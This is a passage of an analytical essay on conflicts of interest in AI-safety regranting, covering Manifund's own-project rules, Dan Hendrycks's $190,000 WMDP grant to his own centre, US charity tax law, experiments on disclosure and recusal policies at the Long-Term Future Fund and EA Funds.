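A committee reduces the influence of any one member's knowledge and favoritism. NIH averages the scores of everyone who votes, and in Spain a candidate needed a majority of a seven-member committee, though having one adviser among the seven still had a large effect. A regrantor has the only vote, so no other votes offset what they know or feel about an applicant. This removes a limit on the worst cases, though it does not increase the influence of favoritism relative to knowledge.

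In Li's theoretical model, a reviewer advises a committee and gains personally when it funds work in the reviewer's own field. If the gain is small, the committee should still follow the advice, because the reviewer knows more than it does. Once the gain passes a certain size, the advice becomes worthless and the committee does better to ignore it. Manifund could likewise veto grants when a regrantor has too much to gain, though it expects to defer often.

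Other regrantors are not a reliable substitute for a panel. Becker noticed that fellow regrantors endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four of his projects, and he reasonably took this as a sign that they respected his judgment. But if one regrantor knows the applicant and four others support the applicant because they trust that regrantor, only one of the five may have actually assessed the applicant.

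Applicants to regrantors also compete less directly with one another. An NIH committee considers 40 to 80 applications at a meeting, and a reviewer who moves a friend's field up the ranking moves someone else's down. A regrantor can approve a friend's project without comparing it to other projects. The money still comes out of a limited budget, but the person who would otherwise have received it may not have applied yet.

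Li's study would be difficult to repeat on regrants. Her measure of quality works because rejected NIH applicants usually have a nearly finished paper to publish. If a regrantor refuses someone three months' salary to try out an idea, that person may produce nothing, and nobody can then tell whether the idea was good.

Neither the American nor the Spanish data include people who never applied, and Li thinks some of the harm from bias falls among them. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she asks whether a researcher who expects unfair treatment will put as much effort into the research or the application. She told the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a minority student, or one at a rural institution, might see a field as "clubby" and decide not to enter it. Her estimate that closeness improves funded research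 by 2% to 3% leaves out these losses, as well as any benefit from cases like Long's, where the applicant asked for money only because a former housemate told him to.

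## Grants to a regrantor's own organization, project or salary

Manifund permits some grants to regrantors' own projects, so its regrantors can sometimes judge their own applications, which nobody in the American or Spanish studies could do. How much a regrantor gains from such a grant depends on where the money goes.

Regrantors who use grant money to pay their own salaries receive the full amount in cash, and nobody else has to agree that the work is worth the price. Regrantors who fund their employers benefit in a less direct way. The grant may make their jobs safer or pay for new colleagues, and these benefits are greatest in small organizations. At a charity with five employees who each cost $100,000 a year, a $100,000 grant from the director covers a fifth of the payroll. The same sum would make no noticeable difference to an engineer who steered it to an employer with thousands of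 staff.

Regrantors who advise a project are often unpaid, so funding it mainly brings them credit, such as a place on the author list. An investment can bring money back, but under Manifund's policy that money goes to the regrantor's charitable budget, which the regrantor can only give away.

When an S-Process Recommender has a close tie to an applicant, the other Recommenders evaluate that applicant instead. A regrantor decides alone, so the host's rules matter a great deal.

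### Manifund's two rules

Manifund has published two versions of its rule on regrantors funding their own work. Under the looser one, regrantors can donate to their own projects, but Manifund promises "more scrutiny" before it releases the money. Under the stricter one, they can "in certain circumstances" fund projects they advise or otherwise take part in, but Manifund applies "a more rigorous bar" and generally does not let them pay their own salaries.

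Suppose a regrantor wants $30,000 for three months of their own research. Under the looser rule, they could recommend the grant and expect Manifund to look at it closely, while under the stricter rule they would first need a reason for an exception. Manifund doesn't explain in either version what the extra checking involves, who does it, or which circumstances qualify for an exception.

Manifund dated neither version. The stricter one is probably newer, since it appears beside a regrantor's praise for FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models that dates from late 2024. The stricter version was on a development copy of the site by March 2025, but the looser one was still on the main site in January 2026, so it is unclear which rule now applies.

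Grants to a regrantor's own employer seem to have been rare lately. Judging by the titles of the 146 grants on Manifund's dashboard for the 2025 cycle, Marius Hobbhahn gave nothing to Apollo Research, Ryan Kidd nothing to MATS, Joel Becker nothing to METR and Thomas Larsen nothing to the *AI 2027* team. Advisory roles are harder to identify from titles.

Manifund answered "no" on its tax return for 2024 to a question about grants to insiders, members of grant selection committees and their families, according to Siviq, a website that republishes data from American charities' returns. Either no regrantor received a personal grant that year or Manifund does not regard its regrantors as a selection committee. It also answered "no" to a question about whether it had a written conflict of interest policy. Tax law does not require one, but without one Manifund's regrantors have little guidance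 beyond these few sentences.

### Dan Hendrycks and the WMDP benchmark

In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, regranted $190,000 to a project on dangerous knowledge in AI models. The researchers wanted to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and then remove it from the models, a process called unlearning.

The money helped produce the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also described a new unlearning method. It cut one model's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The method also removed some knowledge it should have kept, including introductory virology. Manifund now counts the grant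 among its top hits and says WMDP is the standard benchmark unlearning researchers use for hazardous knowledge.

Hendrycks disclosed a conflict of interest on the grant's public Manifund page, *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs*, writing only "I will be helping advise this project." The proposal named Alexander Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nathaniel Li, a third-year undergraduate there, as research leads. It described both in the third person and then continued, "I will also help advise this project", so Hendrycks apparently wrote at least part of it. Manifund allows this, but if he did write it, he helped make the request, reviewed its budget and approved it.

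His statement was accurate but left out the most important tie. Manifund's tax data, as republished by Siviq, list a $190,000 payment to the Center for AI Safety under the project's name, so Hendrycks had sent the money to the organization he runs.

The center was also deeply involved in the research. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, its announcement of the results, the center wrote that it and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, had convened the group behind the benchmark. On the paper, Nathaniel Li and several other authors listed the center as their affiliation. Hendrycks was the last author and shared credit for advising the work with Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI. Li writes on his website that he was an early researcher at the center and that Hendrycks supervised him. The proposal did not mention Li's ties to the center or Hendrycks, and Manifund's 2026 description of the grant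 referred only to "a PhD student and an undergrad".

There is no sign that Hendrycks took any of the money as pay. According to the proposal, it was for the consultants and contractors who collected the questions. Li and colleagues put the cost of the dataset at more than $200,000, so the grant could have covered most of it. The center may have received the payment simply because the consultants needed one organization to sign their contracts. Charities often handle money for joint projects this way.

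The center still gained from the grant. It later asked for donations on Manifund to hire research staff, when it had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time researchers. It cited WMDP as evidence of its strong track record and named Hendrycks as the paper's last author. For a research team that small, $190,000 toward a prominent paper was a substantial benefit. Hendrycks had a conflict of interest through both his employer and his own research, and his statement covered only part of the conflict involving his research.

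It is hard to tell whether Manifund gave the grant extra scrutiny. Rachel Weinberg, who approved it for Manifund, wrote that such research "definitely falls within Manifund's scope". She cut the amount from $280,000 to $190,000, but only because Manifund had no more money left for regrantors. She may have asked about the center privately. The looser version of the rule was probably in force at the time, and Manifund could have allowed the grant under either one.

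With the $250,000 for the center's publication, Hendrycks's two grants come to $440,000.

### Investments that return to the budget

Manifund also helps regrantors invest in or lend to companies. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, an AI safety fund, has arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. When a company repays a loan or Manifund's stake in it pays off, Manifund's general policy is to return the proceeds to the regrantor's Manifund account. These deals are probably recent, since Manifund reported only $40,000 in securities of this kind at the end of 2024.

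Suppose a regrantor with a budget of $100,000 invests half of it in a start-up, and the stake later sells for $500,000. The regrantor can now give away five times their original budget, with the influence and attention that a large budget brings, though they can't spend any of the proceeds personally. If they had given the $50,000 to a nonprofit, no money would have returned to the account, however much good the nonprofit did.

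This gives the regrantor an interest in influence more than in wealth. That interest is weaker than an interest in one's own salary, but it lasts longer. As long as the charity holds the stake, the regrantor has a reason to praise the company, fund its customers and ignore its faults. If the company tests AI models, it might earn more by being lenient with the laboratories that hire it, which would increase the regrantor's budget.

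Manifund argues that investments encourage companies to spend carefully and let the charity reuse its money. That is a good reason to return the proceeds to charity, but it doesn't explain why they should go to the same regrantor. Manifund was explaining the policy to self-funded regrantors, who might reasonably expect to direct the returns on their own donations. When the money came from someone else, the policy could leave the regrantor in charge of far more than the donor entrusted to them. Manifund could avoid this by returning the proceeds to the general pool, from which it sets new budgets.

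A regrantor who personally owns shares in the company has a much more serious conflict. The charity's investment could keep the company in business or raise its share price, and the regrantor could keep any profit on their own shares.

### What US tax law forbids

US tax law divides charities into private foundations, which are usually funded by one family or company, and public charities, which have broader support. The rules on dealings with insiders are stricter for private foundations. Two online directory entries, Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* and Kindora's *Manifold for Charity*, list the tax return of Manifund's charity as a Form 990-PF, which private foundations file.

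The label is wrong, because the data on Siviq come from an ordinary Form 990 and the schedule on which public charities explain their status. Grantable's page also refers to "Form 990 filings" further down. Kindora also reports that the charity does not fund individuals, but the 2024 return shows $1.1 million in grants to individuals in the United States.

Manifund's status could change, however. A new charity has five years before it must show broad support. After that, it normally needs a third of its support to come from the public, and gifts from any one donor count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. A charity that falls short can still qualify with a tenth if other facts show that it serves and answers to the public. Manifund was at 29%, based on the figures in its 2024 return, which exclude one unusual gift of $1.24 million. It was founded in 2022, so a few large donors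 could soon make its status less certain.

The main rules are as follows:

| Section of the tax code | Where it applies | What it forbids | Tax on the person who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4941 | Private foundations | Most transactions with insiders, even at a fair price | 10% of the amount for each year, then 200% if they don't undo it |
| 4958 | Public charities | Giving insiders more than they provide in return | 25% of the excess, then 200% if they don't repay it |
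| 4958, special rule | Donor-advised funds | Any grant, loan or pay from the fund to its donor or adviser | The same rates, on the whole payment |
| 4967 | Donor-advised funds | Advice that brings the donor, the adviser or their relatives more than an incidental benefit | 125% of the benefit |

Section 4941 does not apply to Manifund's regrantors because Manifund is not a private foundation. If a private foundation ran its own regranting program, its insiders would include its directors, its large donors and any staff with authority over the grant. A regrantor who could commit the foundation's money might well count too. An insider could accept reasonable pay for professional work the foundation needed, but not a grant.

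Under section 4958, an insider is someone who has had substantial influence over a public charity in the past five years. Austin Chen, Manifund's chief executive and a regrantor, clearly qualifies. For most regrantors, the answer depends on facts such as how much of the charity's budget they control. Hendrycks's $190,000 was about 6% of the $3.1 million that Manifund gave away in 2024, and Manifund could have vetoed the grant, so he probably was not an insider. Even an insider owes no tax and has no excess benefit to repay if the charity gets fair value, such as research worth $60,000 for a $60,000 grant.

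A donor-advised fund is an account that a charity owns and links to a particular donor, who advises on how to use the money or appoints someone else to do so. If the adviser received the same $60,000 as a grant from such a fund, the law would treat all of it as excess, whatever the research was worth. The adviser would owe $15,000 in tax and have to return the money, and would owe another $120,000 if they didn't return it.

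Whether a regrantor's budget is a donor-advised fund depends on who supplied the money and who chose the regrantor. The budgets of self-funded regrantors come closest, since these regrantors put their own donations into an account and recommend grants from it. At Manifund, large donors can nominate regrantors, who may then also count as those donors' appointed advisers. A budget least resembles a donor-advised fund when Manifund chooses the regrantor and takes the money from pooled donations. Manifund's *Ways to give* also describes a "custom allocation" option, which lets donors add money to an account and divide it among regrantors and projects themselves. This looks much more like a donor-advised fund.

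Manifund in effect told the tax authorities that it held "donor-advised funds or similar accounts", because the form covers both in one question. Its grants suggest that it does not treat most regranting budgets as donor-advised funds. Section 4966 generally imposes a 20% tax on a charity that pays an individual from such a fund, and Manifund promotes self-funded regranting partly as an easy way to support independent researchers. If the authorities classified these budgets as donor-advised funds, Manifund could owe tax on many ordinary grants, including grants to people the regrantor does not know.

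In November 2023, the Treasury proposed rules that would have clarified some of this. Under the proposal, an expert recommended by a donor would not count as the donor's adviser if the expert sat on a committee of at least three people, most of whom the donor had not recommended. A regrantor who decides alone could not use this exception. The rules were not final by mid-2025, and they would apply only to tax years ending on or after the date they become final. Without final rules, the broader wording of the statute governs.

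Probably none of these taxes would have applied to the WMDP grant. The recipient was a charity, and the rules for foundations and public charities do not generally treat other charities as insiders, even when an insider runs them. If Hendrycks's budget was a donor-advised fund, section 4967 could apply, but only if he gained more than an incidental benefit. A salary paid from the grant might count as more than incidental, but credit for a paper probably would not.

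Manifund also requires grantees to promise Manifold for Charity, by contract, not to cause "any private inurement or improper private benefit". Private inurement means that a charity's money enriches its insiders. A grantee could keep this promise and still give the regrantor an important publication or a larger organization to run, so Manifund's own rule is donors' main protection against such conflicts.

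### Knowing one project well

The best defense of own-project grants is that regrantors know their own projects better than any other potential funder does. Hendrycks had already worked with both leads of the WMDP project on an earlier benchmark, according to the list of publications on Nathaniel Li's website. He knew that the US government had just asked its standards institute, NIST, to help write standards for powerful AI models, so the research could influence policy if it came quickly. He also saw that the main risk was having to complete a complex project on a short timeline, and as an adviser he could help reduce that risk. The team released its paper in March 2024, about two months after the grant.

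Regrantors also choose what to work on. Someone who has spent years on a line of research has risked more on it than someone who gives it a donor's money. If donors trust a regrantor's judgment about other people's projects, it may seem odd to ignore it when the regrantor picks their own project.

Almost everyone who starts a project believes it deserves funding, and most have to persuade someone else to fund it. Suppose a regrantor knows that their own project is worth 7 out of 10, while ten strangers' proposals are worth between 2 and 9. If the regrantor funds their own project without looking at the others, the donor misses the chance to fund a better one, however certain the regrantor is about their own.

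On the WMDP grant page, Hendrycks gave his reasons for the grant, his reservations, how he settled on the amount and his conflict of interest. He didn't mention any other use for the money, and the page had no section for alternatives. The grant used up all the money that remained for regrantors, so they had none left for other projects. WMDP turned out well, but that doesn't show whether another project would have done more with the $190,000.

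A regrantor can also pass on personal knowledge. Hendrycks could have explained the project to another regrantor, who would then have weighed it against other grants. His knowledge is a strong reason to listen to him, but less of a reason to let him decide. The case for letting a regrantor decide is stronger when a project is small and urgent and no one else has time to learn about it. WMDP was urgent, but it was not small, and the Center for AI Safety was well enough known to approach other funders.

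Manifund considers whether a grantee could find money elsewhere. It was less enthusiastic about Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS, where he mentors researchers, than about his grants to the researchers he had mentored there, because the researchers had less money and were less visible. But they were arguably closer to him than the program was. Looking for neglected grantees can therefore lead a donor to grants with stronger conflicts of interest, and the donor may have to accept some of those conflicts to fund people nobody else would.

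Kidd partly addressed this problem when he funded the analysis of AI safety organizations, which might reflect on his own organization. He wrote on Manifund that he was funding only part of the project, to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest. If Hendrycks had offered half of the WMDP budget, the team would have had to convince another funder to pay the other half or make do with a smaller dataset.

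## What disclosing a tie achieves

A regrantor can disclose a tie internally, to whoever approves the grant, or publicly. Only the approver can still stop the grant, but some members of the public may know more than the approver does. For example, anyone who read the WMDP paper could see that several of its authors worked at the center Hendrycks runs, a fact his public disclosure had left out.

Regrantors can also publish their reasons for a grant, whether or not they disclose a tie. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to discount a regrantor's opinion, while the reasons help them judge the grant without relying on that opinion.

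When Adam Gleave supported more research by Timaeus in 2024, he published both his assessment of the team and his ties to it. On the Manifund page for Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, he praised how well the team worked, but wrote that he hadn't evaluated its research in depth and didn't want others to defer to him on it. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month, with no seat on its board. Its founder also worked from FAR.Labs, a shared office that belongs to Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, so FAR.AI might earn a little more if Timaeus grew.

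The reasons Gleave gave were arguably more useful than the disclosure of his ties. A reader who knew only that he advised Timaeus might have assumed he understood the theory behind its research, but he had explained that he didn't understand it well enough to judge.

In April 2026, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. He similarly disclosed on Manifund that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. A reader looking for conflicts of interest therefore has to check the colleagues' ties as well as Becker's.

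### Who learns about a tie

Coefficient Giving relies on internal disclosure. Everyone who investigates grants there keeps a list of their relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists and recommends how to handle each conflict, such as telling the other approvers, asking an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or taking the investigator off it. The recommendation depends partly on how strong the conflict is and whether another suitable reviewer is available.

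Staff can put their friends and former employers on such a list before they know which of them will apply, so they have less reason to play down a tie than when they write a disclosure for a single grant. But a new friendship may go unrecorded for months.

Under Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, which was on its website in 2025, the legal team listed "material conflicts" and the investigator had to take certain steps about them. The legal team now "recommends" measures, which sounds less firm. This may be only a change of wording, because investigators must still make sure that approvers know about the conflict and any steps it requires.

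Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also disclosed relationships in its grant write-ups. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy left a few in place because people had already discussed them publicly or they were important to the case for a grant.

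Manifund publishes much more about each grant. It promises to make public the regrantor, the recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's explanation. It argues that this allows useful public feedback and lets regrantors build track records. It also tells potential donors that it hopes to pressure other funders to be more open. But it doesn't promise to publish the regrantor's ties, so readers depend on the regrantor to mention them.

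Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets Speculators remain anonymous to outsiders, but Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses each one and so knows who they are. SFF's *Speculation Grants Program* adds that Speculators are expected to notify one another of their decisions, so one of them could notice a grant to another's friend. SFF's public description of the program doesn't mention a duty to disclose ties with applicants, although its separate instructions to Speculators may include one.

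The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists the organizations that receive Speculation Grants and the amounts, but outsiders can't see an anonymous Speculator's ties.

### What Manifund's regrantors disclose

Manifund's form for regrantors evidently included a question about conflicts of interest, at least in the program's early years. Several explanations use the same four headings: the main points in favor of the grant, the donor's reservations, how the donor chose the amount, and conflicts of interest. Others are comments without these headings, so regrantors seem able to skip the question.

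The table covers 19 explanations that seven regrantors wrote between 2023 and 2026. They came from web searches, so they are not a random sample, and Ryan Kidd wrote almost half of them. His row leaves out a few short comments, none of which mentions conflicts.

| Regrantor | Explanations | Named a tie | Said only that there was no conflict | Didn't mention conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
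| Thomas Larsen | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lauren Mangla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam Gleave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evan Hubinger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Most of these regrantors addressed the subject, but the sample is too small and uneven to give a rate for the whole site.

The four explanations that don't mention conflicts are hard to interpret. When Hobbhahn gave $10,000 to people working on Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models, he may have had no tie to them, may not have thought about conflicts, or may have told Manifund privately. Larsen wrote "No COIs" when he funded AI Digest, which publishes interactive explanations of AI. That is more informative than silence, because an omission could be an oversight, while a regrantor who wrote "No COIs" about a close friend would be making a false statement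 under their own name.

Some grants have no visible explanation, despite Manifund's promise. Its dashboard shows 25 contributions by regrantors to the eight best-funded projects of the 2025 cycle, and six appear without an explanation. These six are mostly small and add up to about $65,000, or 6% of the money. The gap is larger for Mangla, whose Manifund profile shows an explanation for one of her four grants, leaving half of her $100,000 unexplained.

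Regrantors also differ on what counts as a conflict. Neel Nanda called it an obvious conflict of interest to fund two researchers he had mentored. When Kidd gave $20,000 toward Timaeus's early research in 2023, he wrote on Manifund that its founder had been a MATS scholar but that he didn't consider this a conflict. The ties weren't the same, since Nanda had supervised the research himself, while Kidd helped run the program. Because Kidd mentioned the tie anyway, readers could judge it for themselves.

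Kidd made a fuller disclosure with his $15,000 grant to Catalyze, a program that helps people start AI safety organizations. He said that he was its unpaid adviser, that a member of its team had been a MATS scholar, and that it hoped to use an office he had co-founded. He also explained that he could benefit from the grant because funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieve, and he expected many of them to join Catalyze's program. A stranger could have found his job title online but would probably not have worked out that connection.

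Two disclosures can also be more informative together than separately. Larsen and Mangla both work for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. When they gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure, each disclosed that their employer was working with it. Mangla said this had made her think more positively of Lightcone and had likely influenced her grant. Larsen wrote on Manifund that his donation was nothing like a payment for services. Together they gave $60,000, almost half of what Lightcone received from regrantors in the 2025 cycle. Anyone can work this out because Manifund publishes names and amounts, but nobody outside SFF could do so for two anonymous Speculators.

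### Experiments on disclosure

Researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when they know about an adviser's conflict of interest. In the best-known experiment, one person guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look, with advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Guessers earned more when they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

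*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) concluded that disclosure can make advice more biased and that people don't discount biased advice as much as they should. In the experiment, advisers helped people guess the value of jars of coins. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive and $24.16 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration.

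Advisers probably exaggerate for two reasons. They may expect listeners to discount their advice and raise their figures to compensate. They may also feel that a fair warning gives them moral permission to pursue their own interests. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms and found the same pattern when people estimated house prices. Showing people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice helped.

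Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sunita Sah, working with Cain and Loewenstein, found that people who heard a disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing it could seem like calling the adviser dishonest. People felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

Concern for their reputations might restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

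Not every experiment has found that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledged that in some laboratory studies feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm. They doubted that these results would hold elsewhere, because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose.

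### When the listener can say no

Unlike the guessers, who had to name a figure, Manifund can refuse a grant outright. This affects which findings are likely to apply to it.

An adviser who expects a skeptical listener may inflate a figure, but a regrantor who expects Manifund to defer gains little by overselling a project. Declaring a friendship may still make a regrantor feel morally freer to fund the friend, even if they explain the grant honestly.

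Some regrantors have disclosed ties and still been careful. Gleave told readers not to rely on his view of Timaeus's research. When Kidd funded the analysis of AI safety organizations, he asked the researcher to put the main results in a public database so that others could spot discrepancies. But regrantors who write long disclosures are probably more careful than most to begin with, so these cases don't show that disclosure makes people careful.

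Manifund's power to refuse a grant is useful only if a disclosed tie could change its decision. Austin Chen approved the Timaeus grant and thanked Gleave for his disclosure. He wrote on the page that Manifund doesn't generally require regrantors to be free of conflicts, as long as they disclose them to Manifund. He added that Manifund would "very likely support" a grant from Gleave to his own organization for a project he thought important.

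Approving the Timaeus grant was reasonable, since the ties were weak and Manifund's regrantors were already enthusiastic about the group. The remark about FAR.AI is more worrying. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so a grant to it would involve a much stronger conflict, and Chen was inclined to support one before seeing a proposal.

Suppose Manifund rejects any project it rates below 4 out of 10, and a regrantor rates a friend's project 8. Manifund could subtract three points for the friendship and still approve the grant. Disclosure would change the outcome only for a project close to the threshold. Since Manifund's review is fairly basic, few projects that a regrantor likes will be that close.

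Sah's findings suggest that disclosing a tie may also make it harder for Manifund's staff to refuse a grant. They often approve grants in comments on the same public page where the regrantor has just declared the tie, and refusing there could look like accusing a volunteer of favoritism in front of the grantee. Manifund can turn a grant down privately, and there is no sign that Chen felt any pressure. Still, objecting is probably easier at Coefficient Giving, where lawyers review lists of relationships rather than replying to a colleague about one grant.

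Cain and Banker's objection is especially relevant to friendships. A regrantor who overrates a friend is usually sincere, so the host can't tell from the praise how much to discount it. The host would learn more from a second opinion by someone without the tie, which would also be close to the remedy that worked in the 2011 experiments.

Competition may restrain regrantors a little, since donors can choose whose budgets to increase. But a donor may wait years to learn whether a regrantor exaggerated, whereas an experimenter can count the coins in a jar at the end of the session.

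### Privacy and other costs

Publishing a relationship exposes both people in it. A regrantor may be used to public attention, but an applicant who is willing to publish a budget may not want strangers to know about a past romance. The applicant may also find it hard to object to publication if the regrantor controls the money. These are good reasons not to publish every tie.

These reasons are weaker grounds for keeping a tie from the host, Manifund. Chen's condition was that regrantors make conflicts clear to Manifund, which they could do in a private message. Manifund could then publish a general description, such as "close personal relationship", without giving details. Readers would know to be cautious, but they couldn't check whether Manifund had responded sensibly to the conflict.

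Public write-ups may also deter applicants who want privacy for other reasons. Someone looking for a new job, for instance, might not want their current employer to find the application. Manifund accepts that some grants shouldn't be public and recommends taking them to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Open Philanthropy. In its *May 2021* (2021) report, the Long-Term Future Fund offered less detailed write-ups, anonymous grants and referrals to private donors who didn't need to report publicly. It also showed grantees its reports before publishing them.

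That fund has since closed. SFF can't recommend money for independent researchers unless they have a fiscal sponsor, an organization that receives the grant on their behalf. A researcher without a sponsor is therefore left with only one of the three funders Manifund named, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Nobody knows how many people decide not to apply to Manifund for this reason, because they leave no record.

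Being named also exposes regrantors to requests for money. On Nanda's profile, a Manifund moderator removed a comment, explaining that people shouldn't use regrantors' profiles to ask for donations. Anonymous Speculators avoid most of these requests. They may also find it easier to turn down a friend, as long as the friend doesn't know they have a budget.

A less visible drawback is that disclosure can replace a decision about the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and lets everyone carry on as before. Cain and his colleagues still thought disclosure could do more good than harm if people could understand what they were told and nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

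Manifund's headings include a place for regrantors to name their conflicts, but none for Manifund to record what it did about them. Chen's comment to Gleave partly filled this gap, because it showed readers that someone at Manifund had considered the ties before releasing the money. When Rachel Weinberg publicly approved the WMDP grant, she left it unclear whether anyone had done the same, though she could have settled this in one more sentence.

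## Recusal when one person decides

Recusal means that the person with a conflict of interest withdraws and somebody else decides, whereas a regrantor who only discloses a tie still makes the decision. Recusal works on a committee because the other members can still decide, but when a lone regrantor withdraws, nobody is left to make the grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund and SFF both decided in groups and had to work out when a member should withdraw. Recusal caused them little difficulty when another member could judge the applicant, but a lot when nobody else could.

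### The Long-Term Future Fund

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund had no detailed written policy on conflicts of interest. A manager with a possible conflict left a comment beside the application in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers considered whether that person should vote. Any manager could veto a grant. If the conflicted manager's vote had affected the result, the fund described the conflict in its public report and sometimes added an assessment by a manager with a weaker conflict or none.

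Habryka (2020) posted a draft of a fuller policy in *Request for Feedback*. The draft required managers to withdraw if the applicant was close family, a current romantic or sexual partner, or one from the past year. Most other ties required only disclosure. A manager who lived with the applicant, or whose romance with the applicant had ended more than a year before, could still vote, but the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant.

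The draft counted a past romance as substantial if it had lasted more than three dates or two weeks. Friends were close if they spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. A joint project was significant if it involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work. Managers didn't have to report an ordinary friendship.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, was drafting a stricter rule on grants to managers' own organizations. The draft barred managers from proposing, voting for or advocating a grant to a group that employed them, had employed them in the past year or had them on its board. They could only give colleagues neutral information about it. Under such a rule, Dan Hendrycks could not have proposed the $190,000 grant that Manifund paid to the Center for AI Safety.

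One critic called the draft too lax and wanted managers who were close friends or current collaborators of an applicant to withdraw as well. The critic saw little downside to recusal, because a manager who withdrew could still pass on information, and the other managers would have to examine the grant more closely.

Habryka replied that the others often couldn't. The managers worked part-time and could spend about an hour between them on each grant. Usually only one or two of them knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. In his experience, people who withdrew stopped arguing for a grant, which then tended not to be approved. Strict recusal would therefore punish applicants for getting to know grantmakers.

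He also worried that the remaining managers would approve a grant mostly because they trusted the colleague who had withdrawn over a conflict, while their votes would look like independent assessments. For weak conflicts, he preferred to keep that colleague's vote, perhaps with less weight, and to ask more outsiders for references.

Other critics thought the fund should fix its process. One pointed out that a US Supreme Court justice who recuses takes no part in the case, and argued that a policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still decides in practice. The critics wanted other managers to research applications themselves when a colleague had a conflict. They also suggested recruiting managers from outside the San Francisco Bay Area's social circles and letting an outside board or the charity's trustees settle hard cases. Habryka was open to a board but doubted its members would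 have time to think the cases through.

Habryka made a good case that recusal had serious drawbacks for this fund, but these were largely due to how little time the managers had. More hours, or a manager with different friends, would have reduced them. The critics assumed that someone else could judge the application, which may not have been true of the most unusual research.

EA Funds, the part of the charity that ran the fund, later adopted a provisional policy closer to the critics' view. By default, managers who had a romantic tie, close friendship or close working relationship with an applicant, or who shared a home with one, had to tell the fund's chair and withdraw from the discussion and the vote. They also lost access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely, but they could still give an opinion, as an outside referee might.

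The new policy was stricter about recusal than the 2020 draft but looser about disclosure. Managers didn't have to say what kind of tie they had, and the fund didn't have to publish conflicts or recusals. This protected people's privacy, but it meant donors couldn't check whether managers had followed the policy.

EA Funds also made an exception for the problem Habryka had described, for example when the only manager who understood an applicant's research was the applicant's housemate. The fund would first try to pass the application to another good funder. If that was impractical, it preferred an evaluation by the conflicted manager to no evaluation, but the chair and the head of EA Funds had to discuss the case first.

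Managers seem to have applied the default flexibly. One grantmaker said recusal was definite for romantic relationships, very likely for employers and housemates, and probable for close friends. The head of EA Funds thought this was consistent with the policy and said the organization often suggested partial recusal, in which the manager joined the discussion but didn't vote.

The fund closed in August 2026 because its managers had other work they thought was more valuable and their most unusual grants created legal difficulties for the charity, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They did not cite conflicts of interest as a reason. The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and planned to distribute much of the rest through Lightcone Commons. This created a conflict of interest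 because Habryka, one of the managers, runs Lightcone Commons.

Lightcone Commons waived its fees on this money, normally 5%, to avoid any perception of a conflict. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the platform's launch announcement, listed about $2 million from the fund, so the waiver was worth roughly $100,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought fees were the smaller issue, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

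### Why recusal costs less in the S-Process

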